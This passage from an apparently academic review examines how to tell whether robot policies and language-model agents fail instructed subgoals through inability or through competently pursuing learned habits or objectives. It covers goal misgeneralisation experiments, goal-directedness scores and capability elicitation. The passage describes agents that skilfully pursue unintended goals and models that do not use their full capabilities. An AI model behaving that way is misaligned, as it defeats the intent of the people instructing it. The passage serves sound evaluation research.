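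Contact rates also depend on how researchers define contact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reran CF-Spatial with π0.5 and got almost the same success rate, 24.7% against 24.4%. But they counted only the first place where the gripper closed, and π0.5 reached the named object in 30.3% of runs, compared with 39.3% when any touch counted. Counting any touch is a looser test of choice, and the robot can touch both objects in one run. π0's contact rates for the named and the familiar object on CF-Spatial add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of runs.

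Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups, the robot was told to pick up the left one. It went for the familiar middle cup in 8 of 10 trials and picked it up every time. In another scene, told to pick up a can of Pringles, it went for the right object in 8 of 10 trials but succeeded only twice. The cup trials look like a failure of choice and the Pringles trials like a lack of skill, though ten trials per scene are very few.

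Conflict can still contribute to a failure after contact. In simulated runs where π0.5 touched the named object, it completed about 62% with the familiar object present and about 79% with the familiar object absent. The robot may have hesitated between targets, or the familiar object may have been in its way.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues also tried to weaken the habit without touching the scene. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes two actions at each stage. One, a_cond, comes from the policy with its instruction, and the other, a_uncond, comes from a policy that only sees the scene. The robot then carries out

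a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction, and ω scales it. With ω = 1, the robot behaves as usual. Suppose the scene alone would move the gripper 2 cm to the left and the instruction reduces that to 1 cm. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0 and π0.5, the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the left. With ω = 3, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 1 cm to the right.

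The version that needs no second policy gets the scene-only action by running the same policy without the instruction. Across LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's contact rate from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. A version with a separately trained scene-only policy raised these rates to 46.3% and 21.7%.

When the version of guidance that needs no new training turns a failure into a success, the network probably had most of the needed skill already. But if guidance doesn't help, the skill may still be present. If the instruction has no effect on the policy, a_cond and a_uncond are equal, the bracket is zero, and no value of ω changes anything. Guidance therefore can't fix a failure on an unregistered subgoal, however skilled the robot is. Fang and colleagues add that it can't create a missing skill either.

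Their real-robot trials with different amounts of training data fit this. With no demonstrations of putting a cup on a plate, guidance raised π0.5's success from 3 of 10 to 8 of 10. With no demonstrations of putting it in a basket, success was 0 of 10 with or without guidance. After one basket demonstration, guidance raised success on that task from 2 of 10 to 6 of 10.

OpenVLA-OFT gained much less. Using the separate scene-only policy cut its completion of familiar tasks from 78.6% to 41.0%, but raised its success on the instructed tasks only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Weakening the default behaviour left little competent behaviour in its place, consistent with the low upper limit of 15%. The strong guidance setting may also have spoiled some movements, since Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance makes manipulation less accurate.

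In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, even moderate guidance, using the version that needs less compute, lowered π0.5's success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Guidance also sometimes strengthened the wrong behaviour. When they moved a can of alphabet soup and put butter in its old place, the guided robot first closed its gripper on the soup in only 5 of 50 runs, down from 21 without guidance, and mostly went for the butter. The model had come to associate the word "soup" with a location, so amplifying the instruction also strengthened that association.

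### What removing the object leaves open

The limits above describe the effect of removing an object, which may differ from the effect of removing the conflict. An object can block the arm's path, hide another object from the camera or resemble the one the instruction names. Removing it then helps for reasons unrelated to any competing objective, and the calculation overstates how much of the failure rate conflict explains. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would show how much of the gain comes from a clearer table, but Fang and colleagues compare only scenes with and without the familiar object.

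A learned habit can also persist after its object is removed. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took away a bottle of salad dressing that the robot had learned to pick up, and the arm still went to the usual spot and tried to grasp it. If OpenVLA-OFT did the same in some CF-Focused runs, its 14.4% result understates what it could do without the habit, and conflict explains more than 15% of its failures.

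Zhang and colleagues weakened one such pull without changing the scene. In π0.5, the instruction influences the arm both through the parts of the network that process the image and through a direct connection. They swapped the requested object with another one, so that the habit led to the wrong place, and then blocked the direct connection. Success rose from 15 to 81 of 200 runs. By the same formula, the direct connection was responsible for 36% to 44% of the failures. The block probably did no general damage, since the policy succeeded in 196 of 200 runs in the original scenes with or without it.

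The size of the effect also depends on the scenes. π0.5 rarely went for a newly named object in Jiang and colleagues' trials, but in *InstructMove*'s scenes it reached one 72% of the time. A figure such as "40% to 72%" therefore describes π0.5 on 15 instructions in LIBERO scenes, and we shouldn't treat it as a general property of the policy.

Finally, the instruction may be competing with a habit rather than an objective. These robots learned by imitating demonstrations, not by being rewarded for reaching an end state. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) concludes from experiments on six types of policy that the scene selects a motor program tied to particular coordinates, and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous. Closing the gripper on air fits that account well. An agent trained by reward to get the bottle into the basket might instead look for the bottle elsewhere,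 or find another way round if something blocked its path. Such an agent could be harder or easier to distract from its objective than these robots are from their habits, and we can't tell which from the LIBERO-CF figures.

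## What does the form of the failure show?

Success rates do not distinguish between kinds of failure. A grid agent that walks straight past the side corridor gets the same score as one that circles inside it until time runs out, though the difference would be obvious in a recording. Each form of failure has more than one possible cause. Many observers would take purposeful movement as a sign of refusal and confused movement as a sign of inability, which is a reasonable first guess.

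| What the agent does | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly to its default target | Refusal | The command has no effect, or the agent can't reach the flag and does what it knows |
| Approaches the flag, then turns back | Refusal, since the agent got close | An unfamiliar corner sends it back |
| Wanders | Inability | It keeps heading for something behind a wall, or the command itself confuses it |
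| Stalls | Inability | Two opposing pulls cancel out, or the agent treats the subgoal as already done |
| Goes to a third target | A misread command | Training produced an objective that nobody had thought of |

Turning back looks the most like refusal, but not every agent can do it. Suppose the grid agent has no memory and always makes its most likely move. In a fixed maze with a fixed command, it makes the same move every time it stands on a given square. Once it has walked into the side corridor, it can't walk out the same way, because on each square it returned to, it would repeat the move that took it in. It would step back and forth between two squares and look lost, even if its tendency to head for the exit was what stopped it from going further. To retreat, it would need memory, some randomness or a change in what it observes.

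When an agent retreats, the experimenter can move the exit and see whether the turning point moves too. If the agent always turns back at the same corner, the corner is probably causing the retreat, but if it turns back earlier when the exit is closer, the cause is probably the exit.

### Failures that take skill

Research on goal misgeneralisation made competent failure a separate category. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability generalisation, in which the agent does nothing sensible in unfamiliar surroundings. In their platform game, they counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end of the level as a goal failure. Since an agent can touch a coin by accident, they estimated how often it would touch an invisible one. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it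 less often than this estimate implied, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

Another of their experiments shows that a recording can be misleading. An agent moved through a maze of keys and chests, where opening a chest used up a key and only chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. An observer who didn't know about the display might well conclude that the agent had got stuck.

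It can also be hard to tell which target an agent is pursuing. In the platform game, an agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If they had assumed that the agent's learned objective was to reach the wall and placed a subgoal just beyond it, they would have wrongly expected the subgoal to conflict with that objective.

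In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add a condition that matters for off-path subgoals: the model must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Without this condition, a grid agent that can't reach the flag but walks competently to the exit would count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. They call a model capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. This definition, which they describe as provisional, is looser than the sense of "could" used for the grid agent, which allows no further training.

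In one of their experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot often demonstrated that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle, repeatedly incurring penalties that it could observe. It would have scored better by moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

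The two failures look completely different, and Shah and colleagues count only the first as goal misgeneralisation. But following the bot shows only that the agent can navigate and imitate. To do what its designers intended, the agent would also have had to notice the penalties and find the right order by trial and error, and the recording contains no evidence that it could. An evaluator who applies Shah and colleagues' extra condition strictly would need to test that ability separately.

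A failed run sometimes contains evidence that the model had the ability it seemed to lack. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, so inability is an unlikely explanation for the pointless question.

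### Comparing an agent with a device

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for telling competent failures from incompetent ones, based on earlier work by Orseau, McGill and Legg. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. On one, the path comes from an agent trying to reach some goal R. On the other, it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Since the observer knows neither the goal nor the rule, the test averages over all the candidates:

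p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid. Any open square could be the goal, and a goal-seeking agent took the shortest route apart from some random moves. A device could observe only the type of square ahead of it, in the direction of its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

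| Path | Fit as an agent | Fit as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old goal, the gap of about 16 means a probability ratio of about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. For the random path, the gap of 3 means a ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of a device.

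The test classified all four paths correctly, but they were scripted to be clear examples, and none came from a trained network. The result also depends on which devices the test allows. A device that knew its own position could store a move for every square and reproduce the walk to the old goal perfectly, much as the planner-reward theorem shows that one policy can fit many descriptions. If the test allowed such devices, the gap would depend heavily on the weights η.

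The test measures whether the agent is seeking some goal, not whether it could have reached the one it missed. A grid agent that walks straight to the exit would pass whether it could have reached the flag, would have got lost on the way, or never registered the command.

### What 381 robot runs looked like

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified failures of π0.5, a trained robot policy. They took LIBERO scenes in which π0.5 had learned particular tasks, changed either the instruction or the positions of the objects, and recorded 381 runs. An annotator compared each recording with the original task, the changed task and the other training tasks.

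In 69% of the runs, the robot followed a familiar behaviour. This was usually the original task (52% of all runs), sometimes another training task (15%), and in five runs a mixture. The robot followed or nearly followed the changed requirement in 27% of runs. In the remaining 4%, it collapsed, meaning that it failed without any coherent pattern of movement. Under two of the changes, a small shift in an object's position and a reworded location, the familiar behaviour was sometimes still correct. Excluding these changes, the robot followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291 runs.

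These labels are judgements, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs. The two agreed in 90.6% of cases on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.78:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 58% in this case. Agreement on the seven detailed labels, which separate clear from approximate matches, was only 73.5%, with a kappa of 0.61. The broad division is therefore fairly reliable, and the finer ones less so. On one set of tasks, Chen and colleagues also had a program find the training demonstration closest to each run, and it agreed with the annotator in 87 of 99 cases of familiar behaviour.

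What the robot did depended strongly on what had changed.

| Change | Runs | Original behaviour | Another familiar task | Followed the change | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| New object named | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Several parts of the instruction | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| New destination, in a different set of tasks | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Named object swaps places with another | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
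| Named object moves 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

The third row is hard to explain as simple refusal. If the original task had overridden the new instruction, or if the robot had ignored language altogether, the robot should have carried out the original task. In 21 of 30 runs, it did something else it had learned that nobody had asked it to do.

The robot's smooth movements are also weak evidence of whether it could have done what was asked. A robot may carry out an old task well without being able to do the new one, much as OpenVLA-OFT was skilled at its default behaviour but poor at the new tasks. Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" for behaviour that resembles a task from training, without assuming that the network retrieves anything.

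### When the robot misreads the instruction

A robot can fail in an orderly way because it treats the instruction as a different one. Chen and colleagues describe an idealised policy that replaces a new instruction ℓ with k(ℓ), the most similar instruction from training, and does what it learned for that instruction. If a small change of wording leaves k(ℓ) the same, the robot does the original task. If a larger change makes another training instruction the closest match, it does that task instead. In both cases the robot competently does a task it has practised, without registering the real subgoal.

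When the named object swapped places with another, the robot usually picked up whatever now stood in the named object's old position. Chen and colleagues then swapped the objects and also moved the one in the old position by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the robot followed that object to its new place and picked it up. The robot was therefore using its cameras rather than just repeating a fixed movement. It had the skill to track and grasp an object but applied it to the wrong one. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the arm closed on empty air where a bottle used to be, so the same kind of robot may rely more on vision in some scenes than in others.

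The network's internal activity is also consistent with the robot having misread the instruction. π0.5 turns the camera image and the instruction into an internal representation that another part of the network uses to move the arm. For 45 runs in which the robot did a familiar task instead of the requested one, Chen and colleagues compared this representation with those that ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs, and guessing would identify it in four or five.

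To test whether the representation affects what the robot does, they replaced it throughout a run with the representation from a different task, computed from that task's own starting image and instruction. The real scene and instruction stayed the same, and the other task's object was always in the scene. They tried all 50 suitable pairs of tasks four times each. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. The result was similar for GR00T-N1.7, a robot policy with a different design, with 121 of 200 runs compared with none of the control runs.

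This is good evidence that the representation helps determine where the arm goes. It is weaker evidence about ability, because the robot never completed the other task in these runs. It never completed the original task either, though it did in all 200 controls. The replacement contained a frozen image of a different scene, so the arm no longer had up-to-date visual information. The same network succeeds in 98.6% of ordinary runs on this set of tasks, but a recording of these runs would look like a lack of skill, because it would show the robot approaching an object and failing to finish.

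*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an even simpler misreading, in which a single word triggers a fixed movement. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot had to pick one of two objects. The instruction identified the object by its position ("top" or "bottom") or its colour ("red" or "blue"). Every object and position had appeared in training, but the test combined instructions and layouts in new ways. GR00T-N1.6, an earlier version of the policy that Chen and colleagues used, chose correctly every time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour.

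Choosing at random would have given 50%, so the robot was reliably wrong. The researchers concluded that it had learned to move down on the word "red", whatever colour the object there was. An observer who saw it move smoothly to the blue object might think it preferred blue.

Sometimes the robot never receives the new instruction. Chen and colleagues found that the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered robot tasks, had this fault. In two kinds of test, the code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have seemed to be repeating an old habit. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault before running their own tests. They also checked that one set of the new tasks was feasible by writing a program that was given the exact position of every object. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, while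 π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

### What retraining changed

Chen and colleagues argue that the robots learned these shortcuts because, in training, each instruction nearly always went with the same narrow set of movements. The robots could learn which movements went with which words without locating the named object. More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help. Training on all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter left success on swapped objects about the same in three sets of tasks and lowered it in the fourth.

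To fix this, they trained the robot on scenes where the same instruction requires different movements. They mirrored the recorded scenes and the path of the robot's hand, replayed the mirrored path in simulation, and kept the demonstrations that succeeded. They also trained the network on each demonstration and its mirrored version in the same update. Average success rose from 36% to 59% on swapped objects and from 21% to 28% on changed tasks.

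The robot also has to be able to see which movement the scene requires. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored some scenes front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the *ordinary* tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

After training on 400 demonstrations in one layout, a real arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading the 400 demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and pairing the demonstrations raised it to 35 of 40. The extra layouts taught the arm to reach more places as well as to look for the object, so the failures after single-layout training could have come from a misread instruction, a lack of skill or both.

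When the instruction named a new destination, retraining cut completions of the old placement from 29 of 30 runs to 3. When it named a new object, both the original and retrained policies still picked up the familiar black bowl. Every training instruction in that set had named this bowl, even after the mirroring, so the robot had never needed to use the object's name. It seems to have learned to use only the parts of the instruction that mattered in training. These figures count completions of the old task, so they don't show whether the robot succeeded at the new one.

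By the annotator's labels, a retrained policy followed or nearly followed the change in 47.5% of runs on the same 381 tests, up from 26.5%. Some of that gain may come from the fine-tuning procedure, which also differed for the retrained policy.

### Robots that stop or lose their way

Stalling and wandering can happen even in places the agent knows well, though both look like inability. In the coffee-making task, π0.5 chose between objects at about chance level and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that it had learned to move down on the word "red", while the image of the red object at the top prompted it to move up. Policies like π0.5 produce continuous movements, so two opposing signals could add up to almost no movement. If so, the robot might have been able to reach either object and failed only because the signals conflicted. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers didn't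 measure the two signals separately.

The same research includes tests on a real robot arm with a lemon, a mangosteen and a basket. When told to put the lemon in the basket when it was already there, the robot correctly stayed still. When told to put *all* the fruit in the basket, with only the mangosteen still on the table, it often froze. The researchers attribute this to the image showing a half-finished task while the arm was in its starting position, a combination that never occurred in training. Stillness can therefore mean either that the robot has finished or that it can't tell which stage of the task it is at.

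A robot can also skip a subgoal because it treats that subgoal as done. In a simulated fast-food task, every demonstration started with two burgers on the table, and the first step was to pack one. Whenever one burger was left, the next step was to pack the fries. When a test started with a single burger, the robots skipped it and went straight for the fries. This looks like a preference for the later step, though they had practised packing a burger in every demonstration.

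A robot can also wander in a familiar scene. On one set of LIBERO tasks, Chen and colleagues changed only the instructions and kept the scenes from training. GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 94% of ordinary runs on these tasks, but it collapsed in 27.5% of the runs with changed instructions, compared with 5% for π0.5. An evaluator who saw these collapses might blame the robot's motor skills, but the unusual instructions probably caused them.

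### Consistent choices in unfamiliar mazes

Agents can behave in an orderly way in unfamiliar scenes. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained chose fairly consistently between new pairs of objects, although training had not determined how they should choose, and some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

The researchers turned each agent's scores for the objects into predicted choices with the formula

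P(A over B) = σ(V_A − V_B)

where V is an object's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula can fit well only if the preferences are consistent. If an agent usually prefers A to B and B to C, for example, it must prefer A to C even more strongly. The formula was right for nearly 90% of held-out pairs, leaving out those where the agent had almost no preference.

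These preferences can explain why an agent goes to a third target. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred other crosses, while one trained to reach a red diamond mostly preferred other red objects. If someone asked the second agent for a blue diamond and it went to a red ring, its learned preference for red would explain the seemingly arbitrary choice.

When Brown and Young fitted the scores, they treated "neither" (a run that ended before the agent reached an object) as a competitor with its own score, and shifted the scale so that this score was zero. An object's score therefore reflects both how the agent ranks it against other objects and how likely the agent is to reach it. But "neither" covers an agent that wanders for 200 steps, one that stands still, and one that keeps walking into a wall. A recording of the run would show which of these happened.

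All 276 test mazes contained two objects, so an agent that passes over one may prefer the other or may be unable to find the one it missed. For example, an agent may have trouble telling a black ring from its surroundings, because black was the least influential colour in training and the maze walls are also black. Testing the agent in a maze where the ring is the only object would help separate these explanations. If the agent reaches the ring there but passes over it when a red cross is present, the cross is probably the reason. If it still ends the run at "neither", its low score for the ring has little to do with the cross.

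### Failures with a known cause

Call and colleagues (2004) studied a similar distinction with chimpanzees. A person offered them food but never handed it over. In some trials the person was unwilling, for example holding out the food and then pulling it back. In others the person pretended to be unable, for example by clumsily dropping it. The chimpanzees showed more frustration and left sooner when the person was unwilling.

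Behne and colleagues (2005) ran a similar experiment with infants and toys. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient with an unwilling adult than with an unable one, while six-month-olds showed no clear difference. Phillips and colleagues (2009) found that capuchin monkeys also left sooner when the person was unwilling. This difference disappeared when rods made the same movements as the person's hands, so the movements alone didn't explain it.

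These experiments are useful as models because they vary the cause of the failure while keeping the outcome the same and the visible actions closely matched. The experimenters know the cause because they staged it. The experiments don't show that a neural network's inability will look like human clumsiness. A person who can't hand over a grape fumbles with it, but a robot that misreads an instruction may smoothly pick up the wrong object.

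An experimenter could stage failures of the grid agent in the same way. She could train one agent to navigate the side corridors well but strongly favour the exit, and another to strongly favour the flag but without any training on winding corridors. Competence checks without conflict would confirm that each agent had only the intended problem. She could then record both agents missing the flag in the same maze and ask blinded observers to sort the recordings by cause. If they do no better than chance, the form of the failure doesn't reveal its cause in that maze.

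## What if no test without conflict is possible?

All the tests without conflict described so far need a situation in which the agent can reach the flag without giving up anything it pursues. For some subgoals, no such situation exists. If the grid agent has learned to finish in as few steps as possible, reaching a flag at the back of a dead end always takes extra steps, wherever the exit is. If its training penalised stepping on red squares and the flag stands on one, the agent avoids that square, and moving the exit makes no difference.

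The objective may also be unknown, so the experimenter can't tell what to remove. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to walk to a goal square in a text grid. Some grids contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An experimenter who put a flag in one of two equally long corridors, and happened to leave a key in the other, could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the flag's placement created no conflict.

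In such cases an evaluator can still predict the agent's success from simpler skills, train it briefly on the subgoal, or examine its network.

### Predicting success from simpler skills

Even if a subgoal always conflicts with the learned objective, the skills it requires may not. The grid agent has to turn corners to reach the flag, but it may also turn corners on its way to the exit, where an experimenter can measure how reliably it does so. From several such measurements, she can calculate how often the agent should reach the flag if it tries, and compare that with how often it does.

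Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison for language models. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_predicted − R_random)

R is the average return (total reward) for a task. R_actual is the model's return, R_random is the return from random choices, and R_predicted is the return the model would get if it made full use of its measured skills. A score of 1 means full use of those skills, and 0 means no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's skills.

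Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, and the return is the tower's height. If block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. If the model can measure blocks accurately enough to find the tallest pair every time, its predicted return is 17. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poorer measuring skills and a predicted return of 16 would score 1 for the same towers.

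In one of Everitt and colleagues' four tasks, the model can ask for a block's height as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. To measure this skill by itself, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times. Each simulation took the true heights from an actual run, added a randomly drawn error to each, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height. The average of these combined heights is the predicted return.

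The other tasks combine more skills.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out tower heights, picking the best division |
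| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build it, despite random disruptions | The same three, plus building towers to order |
| Combined | Measure, choose and build | All five |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task and subtask for three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their skills, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and, given the margin of error, may have made full use of theirs. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

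GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but when they also had to choose which towers to build, they did no better than the other models. But on the cognitive effort task, several models made full use of their skills. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

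They also tried to change it with the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The effects were clearest with five blocks. But the encouraged model still fell well short of its predicted return. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five models and a wide range of tasks. Calling a task futile or meaningless reliably made answers worse and shorter, while encouragement, promised rewards and threats had mixed effects.

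If a model does worse after a discouraging prompt, it was clearly capable of more than it then showed. The mixed effect of encouragement is harder to interpret, since a model that doesn't improve may be at the limit of its skills or may not respond to encouragement. Discouraging prompts may also work as instructions. In one prompt, Nahum and colleagues told the model that there was no point in trying hard, so a model that then wrote less may have been following instructions.

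### What the prediction assumes

The score is accurate only if the models made a full effort on the separate subtasks, and they probably didn't. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times and stopped, although there was no limit on measurements. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so for an 8 cm block the error is about 0.8 cm after one reading, 0.46 cm after three and 0.25 cm after ten. A prediction based on three readings understates what the model could do with ten, which makes the model look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues' main finding therefore holds despite this problem, because fuller effort on the subtasks would have made the shortfall on the full task larger. But a score of 1 is weak evidence of full effort, because a model that holds back equally on the subtasks and the full task also scores 1.

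The method also has to predict correctly how the skills combine. Suppose the walk to the flag has four stretches, and the agent completes each one 90% of the time when it starts there. If the stretches are independent, it should complete all four in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of runs. If it touches the flag in 20% of runs, and random moves almost never reach it, its score is 0.20 / 0.66, or about 0.30. But suppose the agent completes a stretch only 80% of the time when it arrives from the previous one, perhaps because its memory then holds something unfamiliar. The correct prediction is then 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 46%, so 20 percentage points of the apparent shortfall are due to inability.

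Multiplying the averages can also lead an experimenter to overrate the agent's goal-directedness. If the agent completes every stretch in half the mazes and 80% of stretches in the other half, it averages 90% per stretch. Multiplying the averages predicts that it will complete all four stretches in about 66% of runs, but it does so in about 70%.

Language models often do worse in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether this might cause trouble when tasks are combined. They led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation and then asked for the tower. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so conversation length wasn't the main problem. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the long conversations.

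This check doesn't rule out that the models were bad at organising the work, which would be another form of inability. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. An experimenter would have to test this skill another way in an agent that can't describe its approach, such as the grid agent.

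Everitt and colleagues left out runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones, so it probably had little effect on their results. Leaving out unfinished runs could matter a great deal for an agent that gets lost. Suppose that in 100 runs the grid agent touches the flag 40 times, walks to the exit 20 times and wanders until time runs out 40 times. Its success rate is 40%, but 67% if the experimenter leaves out the unfinished runs. If the predicted rate is 60%, the agent's score rises from 0.67 to 1.11. Leaving unfinished runs out of the subtasks lowers the score, because it makes the agent's skills look better than they are and so raises the predicted rate.

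Even an accurate low score doesn't show what the agent pursued instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers, which would conflict with measuring blocks many times. But a model with no competing objective might also take too few measurements, perhaps because it copied a habit from its training text. So a low score is evidence against inability, but it supports refusal only if there is separate evidence that the model learned an objective that competes with the task.

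All eight models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Nahum and colleagues published more recently, but they tested models of about the same age, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Arghal and colleagues tested a more recent model, but they looked for the cause of its mistakes inside the network instead of predicting its success from separate skills.

### Training the agent briefly

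Another option is to reward the agent for touching the flag and see how quickly it learns to do so. An agent that already knows the way should learn faster than one that gets lost, because it only needs to change what it pursues and doesn't have to learn the route. Under Shah and colleagues' looser definition of capability, quick learning is enough to show that the agent was capable. In the stricter sense of "could" used for the grid agent, it is only evidence that the agent could already reach the flag, because the training may have created the ability.

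The Craftax study described earlier illustrates the difficulty. *Searching for Goals*, its fullest write-up, reports that copies of the agent were retrained on tasks such as killing cows, and that transplanting 0.01% to 1% of the copies' weights into the original agent let it do those tasks as well as the copies did.

Since so few weights had to change, the original agent may already have had the skills. Its training supports this. The ordinary game rewards most of these tasks the first time the agent completes them in an episode, so the agent had probably killed many cows, although it got no direct reward for killing a second one in the same episode.

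But changing only a few weights can still take a lot of training. The retrained copies had 50 million steps to find which weights to change and by how much. A few weights can also hold a lot of information. Choosing one of four directions takes two bits, so a ten-step route to a flag takes 20 bits, and a single weight stored in the usual 32 bits could in principle hold the whole route. Networks don't store routes so neatly, and the Craftax results are averages over 1,000 episodes, which no single memorised route could explain. Still, the number of transplanted weights can't by itself show that the agent learned nothing new.

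The write-up calls the result inconclusive, but for a different reason. The transplanted weights may evaluate actions according to a goal, or they may only strengthen reflexes, such as a tendency to mine coal when it is nearby. This uncertainty matters more for whether the agent has goals in any rich sense than for telling refusal from inability, because on both readings the agent had at least some of the skill before the transplant.

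### How much did the training have to add?

Researchers have tried to measure the difference between bringing out an ability in a language model and teaching it one. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a few bits of information, sometimes from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance if the model already had the ability.

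Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a formula for the amount of information that training adds. Suppose that a model sees n training examples in order. Before it learns from each one, the researchers record its loss, which measures in bits how badly it predicted the answer. They add up these losses and subtract n times the average loss of the finished model on new examples:

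EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

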